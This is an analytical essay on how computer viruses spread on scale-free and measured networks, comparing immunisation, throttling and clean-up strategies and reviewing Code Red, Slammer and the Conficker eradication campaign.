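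| Penalty μ | γ between 2 and 3 − μ | γ between 3 − μ and 3 | γ above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | long | long | long |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | long | not settled | short |
| 1 or more | short | short | short |

The last row holds because, if μ is at least 1 and λ is below 1, an infected node infects fewer than one other on average, whatever the network looks like. For γ below 3, these theorems establish a threshold only in this case.

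### Hubs that avoid one another

In many technological networks, hubs link mostly to nodes of low degree. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that such correlations don't restore the threshold for γ up to 3, even though an infected hub then passes the infection mostly to nodes that can't spread it far.

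A hub with 10,000 links has 10,000 neighbours, whoever they are. If they are ordinary nodes, then ordinary nodes have hubs as neighbours, and the infection can travel from hub to ordinary node to hub. To make this exact, count the links between nodes of degree k and nodes of degree k′ from both ends. The two counts must agree, and summing over all degrees gives

⟨k²⟩ = Σ k′P(k′) × (average degree of the neighbours of nodes with degree k′).

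The left side grows without limit for γ up to 3, while the weights k′P(k′) add up to the finite number ⟨k⟩. So whatever the pattern of links, the average degree of the neighbours must grow without limit for nodes of at least some degrees. The infection can then multiply by an arbitrarily large factor over two steps, and the threshold falls to zero.

This argument treats all nodes of the same degree as interchangeable. Boguñá and colleagues exclude networks with a geography, where an infection must cross many links to get from some nodes to others.

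Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, had studied such a network. At each step, a new node links to all m nodes that are currently active and becomes active itself. One active node then becomes inactive for good, and nodes with few links are the likeliest to do so. The degree distribution is the same as under preferential attachment, 2m²k^(−3), but a node's neighbours are very often neighbours of each other. The average degree of a hub's neighbours is only ⟨k⟩ − 1, whereas with random links it would be (⟨k⟩/4) ln N. For ⟨k⟩ = 6 and 100,000 nodes, that is 5 instead of 17. In simulations the infection had a threshold close to

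λc = 1/(⟨k⟩ − 1),

or 0.2 for ⟨k⟩ = 6, and it didn't fall as the network grew.

Their infection rule contributed to this result. As in the 2001 letter, a node with many infected neighbours is no more likely to be infected than a node with one, which rules out the star mechanism. If each link transmitted separately, a large hub could sustain the infection for a long time, and the threshold for a network of any given size would be lower.

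The threshold probably still wouldn't vanish, because the hubs are too far apart. A node gains links only while it is active, so a hub with k links connects to roughly the next k nodes to join. Hubs of that size make up about (m/k)² of all nodes. With m = 3 and k = 1,000, they are about 110,000 nodes apart in the joining sequence, but each links only to about the next 1,000. The infection would have to cross the rest of the gap through nodes with far fewer links.

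Distance seems to matter more here than clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to link to each other. *Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks* finds that the threshold stays at zero in random scale-free networks with strong clustering but no geography. In the model of *Properties of highly clustered networks*, clustering even lowers the threshold, because it gives the infection several routes to the same node, but it also reduces the total number of nodes infected.

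Eguíluz and Klemm also simulated their infection on maps of the internet's autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make it up. The mean-field thresholds were 0.012, 0.009 and 0.007 for 1997, 1998 and 2000, and the simulated thresholds were at least ten times higher. But the simulations used the same infection rule, so they can't show how well hubs on the real internet would sustain an infection across separate links.

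### Immunising machines at random

Defenders can also try to push an infection below the threshold. Suppose they make a fraction g of the machines immune, choosing them at random. A link from an infected machine then leads to a machine that can catch the infection only 1 − g as often, so λ falls to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out if this is below λc, the threshold without immunisation, which requires immunising at least

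g_c = 1 − λc/λ.

When every machine has six links and λ is 0.25, g_c is 33 per cent. On a scale-free network, λc tends to zero as the network grows, so g_c tends to 100 per cent. With preferential attachment, m = 3 and the same λ, the finite-size threshold 2/(m ln N) gives a g_c of 71 per cent for a network of ten thousand machines and 87 per cent for a billion.

Random immunisation does not restore the threshold because it only thins out a hub's contacts. If defenders protect 80 per cent of machines, an unprotected hub with 10,000 neighbours can still infect about 2,000 of them. Random immunisation does reduce prevalence. By the mean-field equations, immunising half the machines at λ = 0.25 cuts the infected share of the unprotected machines from 37 to 12 per cent.

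Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this in simulations at λ = 0.25. On a network without large hubs, the infection disappeared when they immunised about 38.5 per cent of nodes, close to the 36 per cent they had predicted. On large enough preferential-attachment networks, the infection persisted at every level of immunisation they plotted. On a map of part of the internet with 6,313 nodes and a γ of about 2.2, immunising a quarter of the nodes at random reduced prevalence by less than half.

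In a later chapter, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compare antivirus software to random immunisation, and see this as the reason viruses persisted despite the software. But the argument works best for highly infectious viruses, while their explanation of low prevalence requires weakly infectious ones, with λ no higher than about 0.044 for m = 3. At that value, by the mean-field formula, immunising 27 per cent of a billion machines at random would be enough to eradicate a virus. Reinfection of hubs would raise that figure on a fixed network.

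Random immunisation requires less knowledge than any of the other measures because defenders don't need a map of the network, but they must control nearly every machine.

### Immunising the hubs

If defenders know which machines have the most links, they can protect those first. With preferential attachment, the fraction of nodes with more than k links is m²/k², so immunising the top fraction g protects every node with more than m/√g links. The remaining nodes have a finite second moment, ⟨k²⟩ ≈ m² ln(1/g), and an average degree of about 2m if g is small. Their threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ is then 2/(m ln(1/g)). Setting it equal to λ gives

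g_c ≈ e^(−2/(mλ)).

For m = 3 and λ = 0.25, this is about 7 per cent. Unlike the random share, it doesn't depend on network size. The table compares the shares that defenders would have to immunise under these formulas.

| λ | Six links each, random | Preferential attachment, 10 thousand nodes, random | Preferential attachment, a billion nodes, random | Preferential attachment, hubs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
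| 0.05 | none | none | 36% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | none | 28% | 68% | 0.13% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 71% | 87% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 86% | 94% | 26% |

In simulations at λ = 0.25, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani estimated that they had to immunise about 16 per cent of the nodes, more than twice the figure from the formula. Restoring the terms the short formula omits raises its figure only to about 8 per cent, so most of the gap probably comes from the mean-field assumptions or from how they extrapolated the simulated threshold. Even so, 16 per cent is far below what random immunisation requires.

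For weak infections on a fixed network, the formula underestimates how many nodes must be immunised for another reason. At λ = 0.05 it leaves hubs with up to about 2,400 links unprotected, and such a hub can hold the infection for a while by passing it back and forth with its neighbours. To protect every hub for which λ²k exceeds 1, defenders would have to immunise all nodes with more than 400 links, which is 56 nodes in a million instead of two, but still very few.

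Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also consider a gentler scheme that immunises a larger share of nodes the more links they have. For every k above 1/λ, it immunises a fraction 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes with k links. Each infected node then has at most 1/λ unprotected neighbours on average and infects no more than one of them. The scheme immunises (mλ)²/3 of all nodes, or 19 per cent in the same example.

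Both schemes require a map of the network and authority over its hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that protecting the internet this way would require a global organisation to secure selected routers and domains, and that it was hard to see how one could operate on a network that nobody had planned. The map must also show the links that the particular virus uses. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues calculated in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that stopping a virus by protecting the hubs would mean protecting about 10 per cent of users in a network of email address books, but about 87 per cent in a network of email traffic. They add that if targeting worked, virus writers could switch to a method of spreading that uses a different network.

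### Finding hubs without a map

Cohen and colleagues proposed a way to find hubs without knowing any node's degree. Defenders pick a random node, then immunise one of its contacts, also chosen at random. This favours nodes with many links because they are contacts of many other nodes. In the earlier office of eight computers, picking a machine at random finds the server one time in eight. Picking a random contact of a random machine finds it three times in four, because five of the machines exchange files only with the server and two others lead to it half the time.

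Suppose defenders pick a node at random, ask it to name one of its contacts at random, and immunise that contact. If they do this pN times in a network of N nodes, a node with k links fails to name a given contact with probability e^(−p/k). A node escapes immunisation only if all its neighbours fail to name it, so its chance of escaping falls exponentially with its degree. On networks with γ between 2 and 3 and a smallest degree of 1, Cohen and colleagues found that immunising about 25 per cent of nodes this way breaks the network into small pieces, which stops even an infection that crosses every link. Random immunisation would require nearly all of the nodes. At γ = 2.5, defenders would have to ask about 0.81N times, but they would immunise far fewer nodes than that because many of the answers would name the same contacts. Immunising only contacts that at least two nodes have named further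 reduces the share of nodes that must be immunised.

The share is larger where ordinary nodes have more links, because those links hold the network together without its hubs. Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), in *Improving immunization strategies*, describe another method that uses only local information. They report that in tests on three social networks it was practically as efficient as immunising the nodes with the most links.

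For computers, the contacts could come from address books or connection logs. Defenders need access to a sample of these records and the ability to protect any machine listed in them. If links are one-way, the records also have to show the right direction. For example, choosing contacts from address books finds people whom many others write to. These people catch viruses often but may not send them to many others.

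### Curing hubs faster

Some remedies cure an infection without preventing reinfection. In *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, Dezső and Barabási considered defenders who can't reliably identify hubs but tend to reach them sooner. In their model, an infected node with k links recovers at a rate proportional to k^α. If α is zero, all infected nodes recover at the same rate, and higher values mean a stronger bias towards hubs.

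A node with k links then stays infected for a time proportional to k^(−α), so the reproduction number is λ⟨k^(2−α)⟩/⟨k⟩ instead of λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Under preferential attachment, this average is finite for any α above zero, and the threshold is

λc = αm^(α−1).

For m = 3, the threshold is 0.11 at α = 1/4, 0.29 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1. Simulations with 10,000 nodes agreed well with the formula. Dezső and Barabási concluded that any bias towards hubs restores the threshold, and that stronger biases require fewer cures because fewer nodes are infected.

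Part of the improvement comes from curing every node faster. At α = 1/2 and m = 3, the average recovery rate is 2.3 times the rate without the bias. Adjusting for this lowers the threshold from 0.29 to about 0.125, which is still well above zero.

On a fixed network, a weak bias may not restore the threshold that the mean-field formula predicts. During each of its infections, a hub infects about λk^(1−α) neighbours, and each can reinfect it at rate λ, which gives about λ²k^(1−α) reinfections. For α below 1, this number still grows with degree, so large enough hubs could keep the infection alive below the mean-field threshold. But at α = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, a hub needs a million neighbours for the expected number of reinfections to reach ten, and a network of 10,000 nodes can't contain such a hub.

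At α = 1, a node with k links infects others at a total rate of at most λk and recovers at rate k, so it infects at most λ others on average. The infection therefore dies out on any network if λ is below 1. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues analysed this policy rigorously in *How to distribute antidote to control epidemics* (2008). The total curing capacity it requires is proportional to the number of links, so it grows only in proportion to the number of nodes if the average degree stays fixed, as *Awareness and Movement vs. the Spread of Epidemics* (2011) notes. On networks where every group of nodes is well connected to the rest, the policy reduces the curing capacity needed by at most a constant factor compared with curing all nodes equally.

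Borgs and colleagues also studied contact tracing, in which a node recovers faster the more infected neighbours it has. IBM's proposed "kill signal" worked in a similar way. Tracing performs badly on a star, where one hub has k neighbours, even though it seems to find hubs automatically. If each infected neighbour adds ρ′ to the hub's recovery rate and λ to its infection rate, the hub is infected for a share λ/(λ + ρ′) of the time, no matter how many neighbours are infected. While infected, it infects its healthy neighbours at a combined rate of nearly λk. To stop this, ρ′ has to grow in proportion to k, and the total curing capacity has to grow faster than the number of nodes. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) concludes that tracing may succeed only while few nodes are infected, and that curing in proportion to degree works better after that.

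Tracing is better at preventing a first large outbreak. *Contact tracing in configuration models* (2020) finds a positive threshold on random networks with γ between 2 and 3, where there would be none without tracing. This is probably because a hub that infects many neighbours gives defenders many chances to trace the infection back to it.

Curing hubs faster requires knowing at least roughly which machines are hubs, and tracing requires quick detection and records of recent contacts. With either approach, defenders must keep working as long as the infection lasts, because a cured machine can be infected again.

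### Limiting new contacts

In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed slowing infection at its source with a throttle, which limits how quickly a machine can connect to new ones. He observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. Balthrop and colleagues give the example of Nimda, a worm that tried to infect about 400 new web servers per second, when normal traffic involves about one or fewer. A limit of one per second would slow the worm by a factor of 400, so a day's spread would take more than a year.

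*Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that stopped one variant of Nimda in under a second. The throttle acts on outgoing connections, so it mainly protects other people's machines, and an owner has little selfish reason to install it.

Defenders can restrict hubs without knowing where they are. Williamson's *IM security virus throttling in scale free networks*, an article on worms that spread through instant-messaging contact lists, points out that a worm is more likely to trigger the throttle on an account with a long list. The same limit for every user therefore restricts hubs the most. A fixed cap on the total rate at which a machine can infect others is like the penalty μ = 1 in Bartha and colleagues' model, which removes the advantage of having many links.

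A throttle can end an infection or only delay it, depending on how quickly infected machines are cleaned. Balthrop and colleagues describe throttling as a way to gain time for slower remedies. If owners keep cleaning their machines at the same rate, however, slowing transmission by a factor of 400 also divides λ by 400, which could take it below a threshold. To end the infection, the cap has to be low enough that an infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other before someone cleans it. At one new contact per second, a machine that stays infected for a day can make 86,400 attempts, so the worm dies out only if fewer than one in 86,400 succeeds. A limit that ordinary users wouldn't notice may therefore be too loose to eradicate a worm that finds vulnerable machines easily.

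A throttle also does little against a virus that already spreads slowly or sends itself only to recent contacts. For other viruses, defenders must be able to limit outgoing connections on nearly every machine. Even if throttles block the virus completely, installing them on a random share of machines has the same effect on the threshold as immunising that share. On a large scale-free network, the unthrottled hubs can still keep the infection going.

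## Which networks computer viruses travel on

A hub can keep an infection alive only if the infection can reach it and spread from it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that, because the internet has hubs, viruses would reach them. They thought the connections between people should have "essentially the topology of the Internet, through which electronic mail travels", since many viruses arrived as email attachments. But routers only forward these attachments. The virus infects the computer of the person who opens one, and where it spreads next depends on whom that person emails.

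A footnote in the 2001 letter gives another example, the network of friendships between people who are ready to exchange infected floppy disks. This network has no obvious connection with the internet's cables. Balthrop and colleagues argued in 2004 that each kind of malware has its own contact network, which depends on how the malware copies itself. The table separates the networks that participants in the debate often conflate.

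| Network | Node | Link | Infections that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | a router | a direct connection | none of the 1990s PC viruses |
| Autonomous systems | a separately run network | an agreement to carry traffic | none |
| Web | a page | a hyperlink | none of the 1990s PC viruses |
| Diskettes | a PC | an exchange of disks | Form, Stoned |
| Address books | an email user | an entry in an address book | ILoveYou |
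| Email traffic | an email user | a recent message | Klez |
| Administrator accounts | a computer | an account with rights on both machines | Nimda, Bugbear |
| Internet addresses | a computer | the ability to send data directly | Nimda, Code Red, Slammer |

### The dispute over the internet's shape

In 1999 Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos, in *On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology*, reported power laws in three snapshots of the internet from November 1997 to December 1998, when it grew by 45 per cent. The correlation coefficients were 96 per cent or higher, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because over a limited range a lognormal distribution can look just as straight as a power law on logarithmic scales. Researchers at the time usually called a degree distribution a power law if its plot on those scales was straight enough, a method that Holme (2019), in *Rare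 and everywhere*, describes as inexact and open to wishful thinking.

Ten years later, Willinger, Alderson and Doyle, in *Mathematics and the Internet*, called the scale-free internet a myth. Their main objection was to the router data, which two other researchers had collected with traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses a message passes on its way across the internet. A router has a separate address for each of its connections, so one router can appear in the data as several. Some network operators also use technology that hides their internal structure, which makes a network spanning a whole country appear as a single node with a huge number of links. Many of the hubs at the core of the internet were probably errors of this kind. Engineers also had reason to doubt these hubs, because a router must divide its limited traffic capacity among its links.

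Willinger and colleagues also considered the data on autonomous systems too poor to support a power law. A more basic problem with simulating infections on maps of these systems, as Eguíluz and Klemm did, is that one system may contain thousands of computers and can't be simply infected or healthy.

The argument later widened to networks of every kind. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks against a series of definitions. Only 4 per cent met the strictest, and 49 per cent met none. A lognormal distribution fitted better than a power law in 48 per cent of cases and worse in 12 per cent. Technological networks fitted the scale-free pattern better than most, and 28 per cent of them met a strong definition, which requires an exponent between 2 and 3 and no better-fitting alternative. Those that met it included about half of the maps of autonomous systems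 from CAIDA, an internet measurement group. For viruses that spread between friends, the more relevant result is that no social network met that definition.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that real data never follow a perfect power law, and that even preferential attachment doesn't produce one exactly. They allow P(k) to be k^(−γ) multiplied by a factor that barely changes when a large k doubles, such as a logarithm. On this definition, 49 per cent of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 have power-law degrees. However, no statistical test on a finite network can confirm or refute that its degrees fit this definition, because the definition allows any deviation from a power law up to any chosen degree. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares networks with smaller samples of their own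 nodes, and finds that many change with size as a scale-free network should.

Much of this disagreement is about which networks to call scale-free, and it matters less for viruses than its intensity suggests. Voitalov and colleagues accept exponents up to 5, but mean-field theory gives a zero threshold only for exponents up to 3. A network can also have a zero threshold without being scale-free. Bhamidi and colleagues' theorem gives one for lognormal networks, and Broido and Clauset accept that a heavy tail can be enough for results about epidemic thresholds.

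How easily a real virus spreads depends on how large the hubs are and whether the virus can spread through them. Across all the networks they studied, Broido and Clauset found little sign that ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² grows with network size as scale-free theory predicts. Networks of a few hundred nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. So we can't assume a large network has a tiny threshold without measuring that network.

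### Measured email networks

Two groups measured email networks in 2002 and reached different answers.

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, collected address books from a large university computer system. They kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days, and drew a link from each user to the other users in their address book. The average user had 3.38 links in each direction. The distribution of the number of address books listing a given person fell off exponentially. The distribution of the number of entries in an address book fell off more slowly, as a stretched exponential, but still much faster than a power law.

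Only 23 per cent of the links had a matching link in the opposite direction, which limits how often neighbours can reinfect a hub. Someone with 500 address book entries can infect 500 people, but can catch the virus back only from those who list that person in return. Under the exponential fit, the most widely listed user would appear in about 80 address books. Even if all 80 links ran both ways, λ²k would exceed 1 only for λ above 0.11, so such hubs could not sustain a very weak infection on their own.

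Even without a power law, the same network could carry a large outbreak. Newman and colleagues calculated that a virus could reach about 9,100 users, or 54 per cent of the network, if it mailed itself to everyone in each infected user's address book and every recipient opened it.

Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, studied messages instead of address books. They used 112 days of logs from the email server at Kiel University and linked two addresses if they had exchanged a message. The network had 59,912 addresses with an average of 2.88 links each. Its degree distribution followed a power law with an exponent of 1.81 over a hundredfold range of degrees and fell off exponentially above that.

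Hubs lower the mean-field epidemic threshold in this network to about 0.017, from the 0.35 it would be if every address had the average number of links. The lower value comes from a ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ of about 58, which is implied by the clustering that Ebel and colleagues calculated for a randomly linked network with the same degrees.

However, the logs recorded every link only for the 5,165 student accounts. Other addresses appear only through their contact with Kiel, so most seem to have fewer links than they really had. For the student accounts alone, the exponent was 1.32, and the number of people each student wrote to didn't follow a clear power law. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) points out that part of a scale-free network isn't strictly scale-free itself. Data from one campus therefore can't show whether the worldwide network is scale-free.

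The two studies also measured different networks, and neither is exactly the one a virus uses. Newman and colleagues considered message traffic only indirectly relevant because most messages carry no virus. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* criticizes their own address-book data because most email worms send themselves to every address they find on a computer, not only those in the address book. It adds that mailing lists greatly increase the number of links. A list with 1,000 members may let any one of them infect the other 999, so all of them have a high degree even if their address books are empty.

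Balthrop and colleagues added a third set of email data, four months of messages in a department of a large company. Its degree distribution had a moderately long tail but did not follow a power law. Using messages instead of address books therefore can't fully explain the difference from the Kiel network.

Balthrop and colleagues also mapped a network whose degrees looked nothing like a power law. At a large corporation with 382 computers and 518 users, they linked two computers if any user had administrator rights on both, because some worms copy themselves from disk to disk that way. The degrees fell into four separate groups, presumably because the company managed different classes of machine differently. A worm's author can also change which network the worm spreads on by changing the program. Nimda picked internet addresses at random, but Balthrop and colleagues point out that a version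 that followed hyperlinks to find web servers would spread on a network more like the web, whose degrees probably do follow a power law.

### Code Red and Slammer

The 2001 letter treats the model's slow growth as a strength, arguing that nobody had yet seen a real virus grow exponentially. This was a fair description of the diskette viruses that IBM had tracked, but it was already doubtful for email viruses. ILoveYou infected more than 500,000 systems in May 2000, according to Ebel and colleagues, and disrupted 21 per cent of computer workplaces in Germany. Growing from one infected machine to half a million takes 19 doublings, or one every 39 hours if they are spread over the whole month. The total alone doesn't prove that growth was exponential, but it is hard to reconcile with a virus that spreads slowly and stays rare.

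The letter appeared in April 2001, and in July the worm Code Red did not fit the pattern. David Moore of CAIDA and colleagues found that it infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, with the number doubling roughly every 37 minutes at first. When Slammer spread in January 2003, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines in total, and it slowed down only when its own traffic began to clog the network.

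Both worms scanned, which means that they tried internet addresses at random and infected any vulnerable machine that answered. There are 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If V of them belong to vulnerable machines and an infected machine tries s addresses per second, it finds a new victim at a rate of sV/2³² while most of them are still healthy. The number of infected machines, I, therefore grows as

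dI/dt = (sV/2³²) × I × (1 − I/V).

This is the equation for a network in which all nodes are alike. It omits recovery because the outbreak was over before most owners could react. The doubling times imply that each copy of Slammer tried about 4,700 addresses per second, and each copy of Code Red about four. Every vulnerable machine could reach nearly every other one directly, so all had about the same degree and there were no hubs like those in the scale-free model. Zou, Towsley and Gong also distinguish scanning worms from email worms, which follow the relationships between email users.

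Slow growth is not a strong argument for hubs, because the letter's mean-field equation doesn't predict it. In that equation, Θ grows exponentially while infections are rare, at a rate of λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, and large hubs increase this rate. The slow growth in the letter's simulations is probably due in part to their different infection rule.

The two worms also show that an infection can be far above the threshold and still rare among all computers. Slammer infected nearly every machine it could, but those 75,000 machines were far fewer than one in 1,000 of the hundreds of millions of computers in the world. White's fine-tuning argument, by contrast, assumes that a virus could in principle infect any machine.

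### Explanations that don't need hubs

Computer viruses spread through local contact, according to Kephart and White. This explains their slow growth well but not their low prevalence, because prevalence stayed too high in IBM's simulations of sparse sharing.

Uneven protection accounts for much of that gap. Suppose most organisations use antivirus software well enough to keep every virus below the threshold, but 0.2 per cent of computers are in places that don't, such as a neglected school laboratory. If these machines exchange disks mainly with one another and R among them is 2, half of them are infected at any time, or one in 1,000 of all computers. If R is 5, the share rises only to 1.6 in 1,000. A virus can thus be rare and persistent at widely different values of R, which White's argument seemed to rule out.

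The small number in this account is the share of unprotected machines. A small share is easier to believe than a finely tuned R because antivirus software holds back many viruses at once, whereas nothing pushes each virus separately towards the threshold. The account works only if unprotected machines are grouped together. If they were scattered at random, an infected machine with six contacts would rarely have even one unprotected contact, and the virus would die out. IBM's records fit part of the account, since its well-defended organisations were below the threshold. The records can't be used to test whether viruses persisted among groups of unprotected machines, because IBM didn't monitor the places where that would have happened.

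New and reinstalled machines can also keep a virus going even if everyone who removes it stays protected afterwards. Suppose an infection lasts 30 days on average and owners replace or reinstall each machine every 1,000 days, losing its protection. In the standard model of this process, the steady prevalence is

ρ = [30/(1,000 + 30)] × (1 − 1/R),

or 1.5 per cent for an R of 2 and 2.3 per cent for an R of 5. Childhood diseases persist in a similar way, through births. Prevalence again depends only weakly on R, but these figures are well above IBM's one in 1,000. The model also predicts a huge first outbreak. With an R of 2 and no protection at the start, about 80 per cent of machines would catch the virus before it settled down, and IBM saw nothing like that. A supply of unprotected machines is therefore more convincing as a reason why viruses survived inside poorly defended groups than as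 a reason why they were rare everywhere.

Viruses may have persisted partly because some people were slow to open their email. In *Impact of Non-Poissonian Activity Patterns on Spreading Processes*, Vazquez, Rácz and colleagues (2007) found that email users send messages in bursts, with occasional very long gaps. If a virus sits unopened in an inbox until the user returns, new infections can appear months after the main outbreak. Among 1.7 million customers of a commercial email provider, the frequency of the longest gaps fell as gap length increased, with a characteristic time of about nine months. Vazquez and colleagues predicted that infections would decline with the same characteristic time, whereas a model with evenly timed contacts gives a few days. For six viruses and worms in the Virus Bulletin tables, the decline took 11 to 14 months.

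They tested the mechanism by simulating a virus spreading through the recorded messages of 3,188 university users. New infections declined over about 21 days, close to the 25 days predicted from the gaps between messages. The nine-month figure is less certain because the commercial data covered only ten months, and the estimate had to be corrected for gaps too long to appear in full. The model also leaves out recovery, so it explains why new cases kept appearing but not why few machines were infected at any one time.

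Vazquez and colleagues also reject the SIS model for a single strain, because a user who has removed a virus is unlikely to catch the same one again. Soon after the 2001 letter, eWeek reported a similar objection from the mathematical biologist Alun Lloyd, who said the result depends on cured machines being reinfected and spreading the virus again. The objection is too strong for the 1990s, when many people cleaned an infected machine and changed nothing else. But it weakens the scale-free explanation wherever antivirus software gave hubs lasting protection.

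Reporting effects may distort the lifetimes in the Virus Bulletin tables, but they can't explain the low prevalence, which IBM measured separately.

### How well hubs explain the viruses of the 1990s

The scale-free explanation is weakest for boot viruses. They spread on diskettes, and the letter has no data on who exchanged diskettes with whom. Handing over disks takes time, so few people could have had thousands of regular partners. A shared computer in a school or repair shop might have been a modest hub, but at λ = 0.05 it would have needed several thousand partners to sustain an infection for long by itself.

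The theory applies better to macro viruses, because people sent infected documents by email and at least one measured email network had hubs large enough to lower the mean-field threshold by a factor of twenty. But a low threshold explains only how a weakly infectious virus could survive, not why macro viruses would have been weakly infectious. Concept became the most common virus in the world within two years, which suggests that it was not weakly infectious.

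The survival curves are evidence against internet-like networks, although Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani took them as a sign of such networks. Boot and macro viruses had the same characteristic lifetime, even though boot viruses travelled mainly on diskettes and macro viruses increasingly by email. If the contact network determined how long a strain survived, two such different networks would be unlikely to produce the same lifetime. A common cause outside the network, such as changes in software, is more plausible.

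Hubs may have helped some email viruses persist, but the evidence doesn't support them as the general reason 1990s viruses were rare and long-lived. Local exchange among poorly protected machines explains more of the record: slow growth, low prevalence across all computers, and survival outside organisations like those IBM monitored. This explanation is also partly conjecture. Testing it against the scale-free explanation would require measuring λ, protection and the contact network for the same virus, and the 2001 letter had none of these measurements.

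## Attempts to eradicate real worms

Conficker, a worm that infects computers running Microsoft Windows, appeared in November 2008 and was still spreading in 2026. Four weeks before the worm appeared, Microsoft had patched the security hole that Conficker used, but about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. That estimate comes from *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned from the Rendon Group as a history of the campaign against the worm.

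The first version scanned for vulnerable machines. A second, released in late December 2008, also guessed weak passwords on shared folders and copied itself to USB drives. Someone who saved files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer could therefore reinfect it by plugging the drive back in.

### Seizing Conficker's control domains

Machines infected with Conficker checked 250 internet domains a day for instructions, and a formula generated a new list each day. The worm's author could reach the machines by registering any one of these domains, so defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out the formula, and in early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register the domains first. The group pointed the domains at sinkholes, servers that record which machines make contact but send no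 instructions. Some internet providers used the records to identify infected computers, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009).

In March 2009 the group missed two domains, which helped the author update nearly a million machines to a third version. This version generated 50,000 domains a day, and each machine tried 500 of them, so an update posted at a single missed domain would have reached about 1 per cent of the machines that day. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national domain registries to cooperate, and most agreed. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another. In April the author used this route to install fake antivirus software, and then apparently abandoned the worm.

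The campaign took away the author's control, but Conficker needs no instructions to spread, so the infection rate ν and the recovery rate δ did not change. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some reinfections. A year after the worm appeared, its first two versions were still on between 5 and 13 million computers. The working group thought its greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the infected machines and its greatest failure was not cleaning them.

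The third version offers a rough way to separate recovery from new infection, because it couldn't infect new machines by itself and only replaced earlier versions on machines that already had them. Although it was harder to remove, the number of addresses with this version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. Over the same year, the count for the first two versions levelled off. This suggests that owners were cleaning or replacing many machines, and that new infections offset the loss for the versions that could still spread.

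### Six years of sinkhole records

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole records to follow Conficker in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The records list internet addresses, not machines. A German home connection typically received a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so counting addresses over a week would have greatly exaggerated infections in Germany. The study therefore used the number of addresses seen in an average hour, which misses machines that are switched off but makes countries easier to compare.

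In nearly every country, the number of Conficker infections grew, levelled off and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. At the peak, the median hourly count was 0.1 per cent of a country's broadband subscribers. Like Slammer, Conficker spread very quickly among vulnerable machines but infected only a small share of all computers.

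The median decline in infections was 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year. Infections fell by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by over 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

Asghari and colleagues call the decline a clean-up rate, but it is the difference between removals and new infections. If Conficker had stopped spreading, a decline of 0.9 per cent a week would mean the average infection lasted about two years. If new infections were replacing half the removals, the average would be about one year. Some companies had serious trouble with reinfection, so the true clean-up rate was probably somewhat higher than the measured decline.

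In either case, an infected machine was by then infecting fewer than one other on average, which put Conficker below the epidemic threshold. In the theory, infections below the threshold die out quickly relative to the average infection time, but for Conficker that time was a year or more. At a decline of 37 per cent a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

### Why clean-up programmes made so little difference

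Six of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to help internet providers warn customers about infected machines and clean up the machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries (p = 0.54). A large effect should have been visible, but with so few programmes the comparison could have missed a modest one. Germany's centre also opened only in 2010, after much of the country's response to the worm.

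Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said providers received the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer had a controller. Two North American providers that warned customers reported that some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Finland, which has had a system for notifying customers since 2005, kept its infection rate consistently low.

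Differences in software maintenance explain more of the variation in infection between countries. After adjusting for how many computers ran vulnerable versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues found that software piracy and a general index of technological development accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in peak infection. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times those of similar countries with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which also turns off automatic removal of malware.

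In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. People with infected machines were apparently less likely than others to upgrade or replace them. Ordinary replacement could therefore account for much of the decline, with deliberate cleaning contributing little.

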